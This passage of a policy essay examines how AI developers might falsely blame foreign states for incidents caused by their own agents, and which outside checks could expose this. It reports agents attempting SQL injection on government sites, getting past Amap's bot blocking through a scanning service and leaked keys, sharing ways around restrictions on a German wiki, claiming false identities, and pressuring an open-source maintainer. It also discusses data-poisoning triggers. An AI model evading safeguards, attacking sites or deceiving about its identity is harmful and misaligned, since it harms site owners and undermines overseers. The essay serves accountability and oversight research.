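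The earlier decision rule helps explain why. It left out silence, which is an option for a developer whose part in an incident is still unknown. Suppose the losses are again 100 for admitting that the model acted alone, 40 for blaming a state and 300 for exposure, and that the public punishes a cover-up as harshly as a lie. If the chance of exposure is p in either case, silence has an expected loss of 400p, because the developer loses the 100 and the 300 only if someone finds out. A false accusation has an expected loss of 40 + 300p.

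With these numbers, the false accusation never produces the smallest loss, because silence produces a smaller one whenever p is below 0.4 and admission does whenever p is above 0.2. At p = 0.1, the loss is 40 for silence, 70 for the accusation and 100 for admission. At p = 0.3, the losses are 120, 130 and 100, so admission is the developer's best choice. In practice the accusation is probably even worse for the developer, because accusing a government draws attention to an incident that nobody may have connected with the company.

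A developer is tempted to make a false accusation mainly when it can no longer stay silent, because outsiders know that its model took part but not whether anyone directed it. The invented ministry case fits this description. Anthropic's incidents don't, because the victims it contacted hadn't noticed anything. Neither does the Hugging Face case, because the evidence already pointed to OpenAI's own network.

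These cases can't show how often developers succeed in blaming someone else, because they came to light only when a developer disclosed them or outsiders found the evidence. A false accusation that everyone still believes would look like an ordinary report of state hacking.

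## Agent activity that no developer has claimed

Staying silent is the easiest way for a developer to let a foreign state take the blame. It is also the hardest to prove deliberate, because a developer that doesn't know its agent was involved would also stay silent.

In 2026, independent researchers found several episodes in which AI agents had misused or attacked websites and no company had claimed the agents. Nobody is known to have blamed a government for any of these episodes. The agents were mostly looking for ordinary facts with no intelligence value, but if the targets had been more sensitive, the traces the agents left could have led investigators to suspect the wrong country.

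### Canadian divorce records

On 28 May and 9 June 2026, AI agents sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attack code, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты* reports that three of these attempted SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands in a search field, hoping the server will run them. The server returned an empty page each time.

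Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published the discovery on 30 September in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a paper for Transluce, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. They found the requests in the public records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that will fetch a page for anyone who asks. The agents had sent their requests through the archive, so the Canadian server's logs would presumably have shown visits from Portugal.

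Transluce said it could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity from about the same time that it had attributed to OpenAI's agents. Those agents had also used Arquivo.pt, searched relentlessly for obscure facts and tested websites for weaknesses. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Transluce report, describes agents targeting Data USA, a public statistics site, on 28 May, the same day as the first Canadian requests. The researchers tied at least some of the activity in that report to OpenAI.

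This evidence is suggestive, but other developers' agents might behave the same way if they had a hard research question and limited access to the web. Anyone can use Arquivo.pt, and SQL injection is an old hacking technique. Even proof that an OpenAI model sent the requests would not show whether OpenAI or one of its customers was running it.

Agents also targeted the US Department of Education, sending more than 200,000 requests to its site for civil rights data on schools on 17 June, including a crude SQL injection. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that Transluce matched their search to a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well a model finds information online. The match suggests somebody was testing or training a model, not spying, but it doesn't identify the developer. Another agent tried to register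 for data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research". On its own, the name is weak evidence of who developed the agent, because an agent can enter any name.

OpenAI's reply was hard to interpret, partly because news outlets paraphrased it differently. According to RTVI, the company told Reuters that it knew of reports that its models had tried to reach publicly available information on Canadian government sites. According to Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*, OpenAI acknowledged that it knew of the attempts themselves. OpenAI does not admit to the injection attempts in either version. It also said that it was reviewing the findings and in contact with Canadian officials. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), dated 24 October, gives no later answer.

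The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no sign that anyone had compromised government systems, and said that public sites receive automated and potentially malicious requests all the time. Staff at an archive that gets many such requests have little reason to ask who sent 899 of them. The same researchers found agents aggressively probing websites of the White House and the Department of War, where staff might be much quicker to suspect a foreign intelligence service.

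### Tencent's tests and Alibaba's maps

A second group of researchers, the Swarmchasers, looks for traces of unclaimed agents on the open web, and found one set while it was still running. On 4 October, Perez, Elasky and colleagues (2026) reported in *We found a Chinese agent fleet* that agents "likely from Tencent Hy", the model family of the Chinese technology company Tencent, were trying to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. The agents were looking for data on which entrances visitors use at parks, museums, zoos and hospitals, and found, for example, that 71% of visitors to Chengdu Zoo use the north gate.

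Amap blocks automated visitors, so the agents looked for ways around it. They mostly used urlquery.net, a free security service that opens suspicious links in its own browser and publishes a record of each scan. They also tried access keys they had found in public code. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* gives a total of 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, while other reports give more than 2,600. Most failed, but one company's exposed key returned real data, and the researchers couldn't tell whose account Amap had billed for it.

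The evidence linking the agents to Tencent's servers was strong from the start. The agents sent their results to temporary inboxes, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the 16 readable ones had been set up from Tencent Cloud, the company's hosting business. One request from the agents' code reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address appeared publicly. Only the system that created the inbox could have known the address by then. The requests also passed through a relay named "hysandbox-ats", which seems to refer to a sandbox for Hy models.

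The evidence that Tencent itself was responsible was weaker. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) noted that anyone can rent space on Tencent Cloud, that a relay's operator can give it any name, and that no record identified the model.

Some of the agents pointed to a different company, and an investigator who believed them would have accused the wrong one. They had labelled 211 of their scans "claude", and when the researchers hid a message to them in the text of their own report, one replied that it was Anthropic's Claude. The researchers doubted this. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) describes how they compared 426 of the agents' programs with code they had asked 12 models to write. About two thirds of the agents' programs fitted on a single line, compared with 3% to 10% of those by the Claude models. The researchers also asked models who they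 were, with no other instructions. Tencent's Hy3 claimed to be Claude in 29 of 36 trials and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 9 of 44, though neither did so when asked in Chinese. A model may call itself Claude because it was trained on Claude's answers, or because the software around it tells it to.

Tencent responded on 16 October. Its AI unit said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and that the activity did not come from its own models. It said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and promised tighter network controls and monitoring. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) described this as apparently the first such acknowledgement by a major Chinese company. Alibaba declined to comment.

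The operator is now known, but the developer of the models isn't. Tencent's answer may well be true, but it also protects its own products, since customers who use Hy have less to worry about if another company's model misbehaved. The Swarmchasers' first report said the agents' code matched both Tencent's Hy4 and GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Only the GLM match fits Tencent's explanation, and the Swarmchasers' full report left the question open. Tencent could help settle it by naming the models it was testing.

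Tencent's denial of deliberate targeting is true only in a narrow sense. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* points out that the tasks seem to have asked for data that only Amap displays. The agents could have tried to get past Amap's defences without anyone at Tencent telling them to, because someone had given them a question they couldn't answer otherwise.

Alibaba's maps are an unlikely target for a Chinese intelligence service, but TechRadar also reports that on 30 September the agents were seeking a dashboard of cancer statistics in British Columbia. An official there who traced the activity would have found servers in Hong Kong and agents whose date labels followed China's time zone. Anthropic's Jacob Klein had cited infrastructure and working patterns as reasons to attribute the 2025 spying campaign to the Chinese state, but here similar clues came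 from a company's product tests. The timing of the Amap scans was evidence against state involvement. They peaked on a Sunday in the middle of China's National Day break, when most office workers would have been at home, whereas the hackers in the 2025 campaign had stopped work for a Chinese holiday.

### A German wiki that OpenAI staff knew about

Tencent took twelve days to respond to the first report, and nothing published shows that its managers knew about the agents before then. OpenAI's silence over DseWiki, a German programming wiki, is harder to excuse. Between late May and late June, agents used the site as a message board to share answers to a timed test and advice on getting past restrictions. They made more than 15,000 edits. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup whose name began with "ZZZ".

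eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* lists evidence connecting them with OpenAI: account names such as "OpenAIResearcher", traffic from the service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages, and visits from internet addresses associated with the company. None of these is conclusive, but together they are much stronger evidence than anything in the Canadian case. OpenAI has since confirmed the activity.

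Reuters made the episode public in early September. OpenAI officials had learned about it weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, Outlook Business' summary of the Reuters report. The visits from OpenAI's addresses may mean that some staff knew much sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after those visits, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the messages and shut the agents down. SiliconANGLE reports that the visits came after the activity had ended. The order matters because the agents stopped about two and a half weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If Fortune is right, somebody at OpenAI probably knew in June that its agents were using a stranger's website to evade their restrictions, whereas on SiliconANGLE's account the visits show only that somebody looked afterwards.

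This is the best evidence so far that a developer knew about such activity and kept it from the public. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted anyone else to take the blame. The wiki's moderator was dealing with a nuisance, and nobody suspected a government.

### Not knowing, not looking and not telling

A company may also stay silent because it has avoided finding out whether the agent was its own. With the invented figures used earlier, knowing silence had an expected loss of 400p, where p is the chance of exposure. Suppose the public is more lenient towards a company that did not know, so that the added loss from exposure is 100 instead of 300. The expected loss then falls to 200p. At p = 0.3, that is 60, compared with 120 for knowing silence and 100 for admission. A developer that cared only about its own losses would do best not to search its logs.

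OpenAI's recent conduct doesn't fit that description. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion if OpenAI hadn't eventually told the government. He said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Both an honest company and one hoping the problem would go away could give that reason.

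Two dates can help to tell such cases apart. The first is when an alert or an employee first connected the agents with the outside site, and the second is when that information reached someone with the authority to disclose it. An engineer who shuts down a misbehaving test may never think to tell the lawyers, so knowledge in one team doesn't prove that the company chose to stay silent. The case that it did so deliberately is much stronger if managers discussed the victim and decided to wait, or if the company blocked its agents from the site without warning the owner. Yahoo's long silence about the 2014 theft was so damning because its security chief had told senior managers and lawyers within days.

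On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during tests run by the testing company Irregular, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Associated Press. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed a fault in tests it ran with Irregular, and Meta had reported a similar case on 5 August, so Google had good reason to check its own tests by early August. Without knowing when Google found the break-ins, we can't tell whether it found them then and kept quiet for over a month, or was slow to check and found them only when the newspaper asked.

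An operator's response to a public warning can also help outsiders judge whether it is trying to hide. On 5 October someone left a note in one of the Tencent agents' inboxes, citing the Swarmchasers' report. The scans stopped 38 minutes later but resumed within eight hours, and Perez and colleagues saw no sign that the note had changed how the agents set up their inboxes. An operator trying to hide would more likely have shut down the agents or moved them. Tencent's staff may not have been watching, especially during a national holiday.

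A developer has a harder time claiming ignorance once outsiders have published the dates and addresses involved. Transluce gave OpenAI two dates, a named archive and a target, which should narrow the search considerably. Such discoveries are also getting easier. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data on the German wiki to his own AI agent and had it search for odd names and phrases that the other agents reused. Within hours of the Reuters report, he was sharing sites that it had missed. That raises p for any developer relying on silence, but only where agents leave traces in public. Agents in the invented foreign ministry's mail servers would leave no public traces, so its government would have to decide what to do about its neighbour without that evidence.

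## Outside checks on a developer's account of an incident

The ministry's government would have to rely on others to check the developer's account. Suppose that three days after the intrusion, with both countries moving troops to the border, the developer announces that the neighbour's intelligence officers misused its model, when in fact the agent acted alone. To help the ministry, a check would have to show that the claim is false before anyone retaliates, perhaps within days, and use evidence that the developer can't withhold or edit. No existing check reliably does both, although several would probably expose the false claim eventually.

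### Investigators whom the developer invites

The best example so far of outsiders using a developer's records to investigate an incident is METR and Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including what prompts and instructions the agents had received. In the ministry case, an honest answer to that question would refute the developer's claim, because the prompts would contain no order to attack.

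Wijk and colleagues reported the terms of their investigation. The three of them worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of message boards since May and their later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also barred its own researchers from using. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask the company for data.

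The investigators' findings depended heavily on which data OpenAI chose to supply. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but a developer giving a false account could have stopped supplying data after the first batch.

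OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. These investigators admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings.

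The outside investigators published 28 days after agreeing the terms and 44 days after the attack ended, which was quick for such a large investigation but would be too slow for the ministry. OpenAI had already admitted responsibility when it invited them, and a lying developer would have little reason to invite anyone. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to accept "NTSB-level access", by law if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can demand a company's records and writes its own conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which no longer has any members, never had the power to demand records.

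State attorneys general can compel a developer to hand over evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a group of them had told OpenAI to preserve its records, which a company may otherwise delete routinely as they age. But compulsion can be slow. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and was still complaining about the response when the state sued on 16 November.

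### Evaluators who are already inside

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with some of the access its staff have, could start investigating on the day of the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to bring them in. Apollo Research, which hoped to do this work itself, argued for them that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

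Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders the most access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

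METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding customer data protects privacy but seriously hinders testing a claim of state misuse, because the evidence that spies opened an account would be what they typed, how they paid and where they logged in, all of which is customer data. METR could search the company's internal test records, and finding the agent there would refute the claim. If the agent had been doing a harmless task for an ordinary customer, METR might not be able to tell that customer from a spy.

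OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who thought this fell far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

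Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so an agent from another project could fall outside it. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

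Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions informally that the foreign officers in the announcement never existed. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could publish that it had declined and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions. An alert reader might draw the right inference, but only after Apollo's report came out, which could be months after the crisis.

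These terms are still better than those METR accepted a year earlier. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), on a test of whether criminals could make an OpenAI model dangerous, notes that a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the review to OpenAI for approval.

Auditors are further from the events. In the White House accord on "super intelligence", which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed in September, companies made a voluntary promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI counts its new assessments towards that promise. Illinois has put outside audits into law, in SB 315. An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its own procedures over some past period. If a developer had rules about the evidence needed to accuse a government, an auditor might eventually discover that it had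 made an accusation without that evidence. That would help discourage the next false accusation but would come too late for the ministry.

### What developers must report

Reporting laws can make a developer explain an incident to officials early on, when a false explanation carries some legal risk. Whether these laws would apply in such a case depends on how they define an incident.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) quotes the legislature's concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the law's reporting categories are divided differently. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists, among others, "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights" and "loss of control", both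 of which count only if they injure or kill someone. A spy who opens an account and types instructions does not access, modify or copy the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the definition applies when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer whose model carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused a $2 billion blackout would have to report it. If the developer said that foreign officers had supervised the attack, it could argue that this category didn't apply, which gives developers a small extra reason to say that a person was in charge.

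In the ministry case, probably neither explanation would trigger a report, since nobody was hurt and the stolen messages are unlikely to cost $1 billion. Developers must report qualifying incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some urgent cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Many lies about espionage would not concern catastrophic risk, so the ban would not cover them. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

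New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, covered incidents that included breaches by outside attackers and "alarming behavior from the models themselves", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The bill's text listed "unauthorized use" of a model separately from a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Either would have been covered if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer couldn't have avoided reporting by switching from one explanation to the other.

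New York then moved its law closer to California's. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026 and that enforcement starts on 1 January 2027. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that a developer has 72 hours to report after it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, noted that companies could hedge their reports by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties did. A developer could use the same hedge to blame a convenient foreign actor in an early report.

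The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, including death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Although the Act mentions "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as separate sources of risk, a developer can't avoid the duty to report a serious incident by blaming a state. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable models. Under the code, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, describe the inputs that led to the model's harmful outputs, and keep the authorities informed until the matter is resolved. The EU has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

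Of these rules, Europe's would do most to expose the false claim, because the developer would have to describe instructions that no officer had given. But the developer would still be describing its own logs, and the public might never see the report. And the theft of diplomatic messages might not count as a serious incident, especially if neither country were in the EU.

Governments may also lack a plan for acting on such a report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response, and recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends one response when an AI deliberately resists control and another when the loss of control is accidental, but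 does not cover how officials would verify which had happened. If a developer falsely blamed a state, that could keep officials from considering either response.

### Employees who know better

An engineer who had read the logs could expose a false claim within hours. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Developers may not stop them from making these reports or retaliate against them for doing so. The law doesn't protect disclosures to a journalist or the ministry. It also may not cover the person who knows the truth, who could work in customer accounts or public relations. California's general whistleblower law covers such employees, but only if they reasonably suspect that somebody has broken a law, and a dishonest press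 release isn't always illegal.

Employees also know they can lose their jobs. OpenAI recently fired three people who had worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. His colleagues may become more cautious about helping outsiders, though his role doesn't show why OpenAI fired him. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments set up disclosure channels and safeguards for developers' employees. In a crisis, a channel would be much more useful if somebody with authority responded the same day.

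### Evidence that the developer doesn't hold

The victim may have evidence first, as Hugging Face did. But the Institute for Security and Technology cautioned that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it is an AI company that defends itself with AI. The ministry's logs would show what the agent did and where it connected from. If the connections led back to the developer's test network, the story about a spy's account would look doubtful within a week or two. If the agent worked through an ordinary account, the logs would fit both explanations.

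Outside researchers, who rely on traces that agents leave on the open web, could add very little in this case.

Intelligence agencies might be the first to learn who was responsible. If they were already intercepting the neighbour's communications, they might find its officers asking each other who had broken into the ministry. Few governments would publish such intercepts, and the neighbour can't easily prove that it wasn't involved.

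Governments can also collect their own evidence about models. The UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that agents had taken 17 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. In 2024, many experts suspected a state of using a similar method to plant a back door in the compression tool XZ Utils. The British testers could trace the new attempt to an agent from their records, which they had only because they ran the tests themselves.

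An international body could combine these sources. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed a consortium of experts from universities and companies, with no government members, that would investigate major cyberattacks with the victims' cooperation and publish its evidence and methods for review. Microsoft, which had its own interest in better attribution, paid for the study. No such consortium is known to exist. If one were created, it would be well placed to assess a claimed link to a foreign state, but it would still need the developer's logs to find out whether a person had directed the model.

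Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a more modest check, a centre set up through the US Department of Homeland Security where developers and security agencies would share threat information. Other developers could then check whether the alleged spies had also appeared on their systems. The proposal concerns tampering with models. The centre's members would also see American evidence that the accused government could not.

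The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. If an American developer wrongly blamed China, US officials could use the channel to raise the accusation with Beijing before acting on it. China would deny it, but might also provide information that others could check, such as who had rented a server. The ministry's government would benefit from the channel only if one of the two countries passed on what it knew.

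| Check | Evidence it sees | Bias it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited investigators | Prompts, transcripts and staff, within agreed limits | Lying, or too little proof for the convenient answer | The developer decides whether and when to invite them |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tests and monitoring | Careless internal investigations | Customer records may be off limits |
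| Auditors | Past procedures and files | Repeated carelessness | They usually arrive months later |
| Reports required by law | The developer's own description | Silence, if the incident qualifies | Narrow definitions, and officials may not investigate |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they saw at work | Lying and deliberate silence | Fear of dismissal and gaps in protection |
| Victims' records | The agent's actions and connections | Silence, and stories that don't fit the traces | They don't contain the prompts |
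| Outside researchers | Traces on public websites | Silence | They can't see into closed systems |
| Government intelligence | Communications and earlier operations | False claims about a state | Secrecy and political interests |
| International attribution body | What victims and members share | Weak evidence against a state | It doesn't exist |
| US–China channel | What either government chooses to reveal | Mistaken accusations between those two countries | It has no independent evidence |

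### A minimum standard for blaming a state

Since most of these checks are slow, it would help if readers could tell on the first day how much evidence lay behind an accusation. Before announcing that a state misused its model, a developer could meet five conditions:

1. It has evidence that a person directed the harmful actions, and has shown the relevant instructions to somebody outside the company.
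2. It has separate evidence that this person worked for the state it names.
3. It has tested whether its model acted alone or its own staff were careless, and explains why it rejected each possibility or what part it played.
4. It gives its confidence in the human direction and in the state link separately, and explains what its terms mean.
5. It promises to correct mistakes promptly and to leave the original wording visible.

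This list combines lessons from several sources, and no regulator has adopted it. METR and Redwood's seven questions covered the prompts and instructions. RAND's proposed consortium would have published its evidence on who was responsible. Testing a model's own part in an incident comes from Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rated confidence in the actor separately from confidence in the reason. The list includes a duty to correct because Microsoft left its crash-dump explanation uncorrected for months.

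Anthropic's 2025 accusation against China would have met only part of this standard. The company described how people had directed Claude, but no outsider is known to have examined the prompts. It also never explained how it had ruled out Claude acting alone, perhaps because the answer seemed obvious, though one paragraph would have been enough.

Evidence of a state link is easy to overrate. The Vanguard reports that Cohere, a competing AI developer, said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Such an upload could come from a default setting or something the model picked up in training just as easily as from Chinese espionage, but someone who found it in a victim's logs might take it as proof of espionage.

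The standard is harder to apply if a state may have secretly altered the model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a state could do this by planting text in the training data, so that the model later does harm without further orders. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of various sizes. In such a case, the state would be partly to blame even though nobody was operating the model. A dishonest developer might use this as an excuse, because it explains why there was no spy's account and is very hard to disprove. The developer should therefore have to produce the planted data, or a trigger that reliably reproduces the behaviour, before anyone accepts this explanation. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from, which would help an honest developer produce that evidence.

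A developer can't always meet all five conditions in three days, but it can still warn the ministry at once, pass on technical traces, and say publicly that its agent was involved but that it doesn't yet know why.

### Objections

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access and sometimes for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, although the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids fees, but its footnote shows that dependence on access can also influence what investigators write. Public funding and a legal right of entry would reduce both kinds of dependence. Until then, the terms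 that let an evaluator publicly dispute a redaction are useful because they reveal some of the pressure.

Governments may also prefer to blame a foreign state. A minister may find it easier to denounce a rival than to explain why regulators allowed a dangerous model on the market, and a country with a large AI industry has revenue to protect. These incentives don't always determine what a government does. California sued OpenAI even though venture capital, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But California wasn't in a dispute with a foreign power that it could blame instead. The ministry's government is in such a dispute, so it should at least ask experts from a third country to look at the prompts.

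The public can't check secret evidence, but publishing it may reveal how an agency spies or how a developer detects intruders. These reasons for secrecy apply mainly to evidence that links the incident to a state. Evidence that a person directed the model is in the developer's own records, which the developer can show to an evaluator after removing names and technical details. A developer that cites national security to withhold both kinds of evidence is asking for much more trust than it needs.

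Harsh penalties can encourage developers to stay silent. With the invented figures used earlier, a developer does better by staying silent than by admitting that its model acted alone if the chance of exposure is below 0.25. A fine of 100 for every such incident, whether the developer admits it or others find out, would raise that threshold to 0.4. If the law instead reduced the loss for a prompt admission from 100 to 60, the threshold would fall to 0.15.

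American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Claimants also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit. A similar reporting rule for AI could forgive developers that report early and correct their first explanation, and reserve heavy fines for those that keep accusing a foreign government after their own logs show it wasn't involved.
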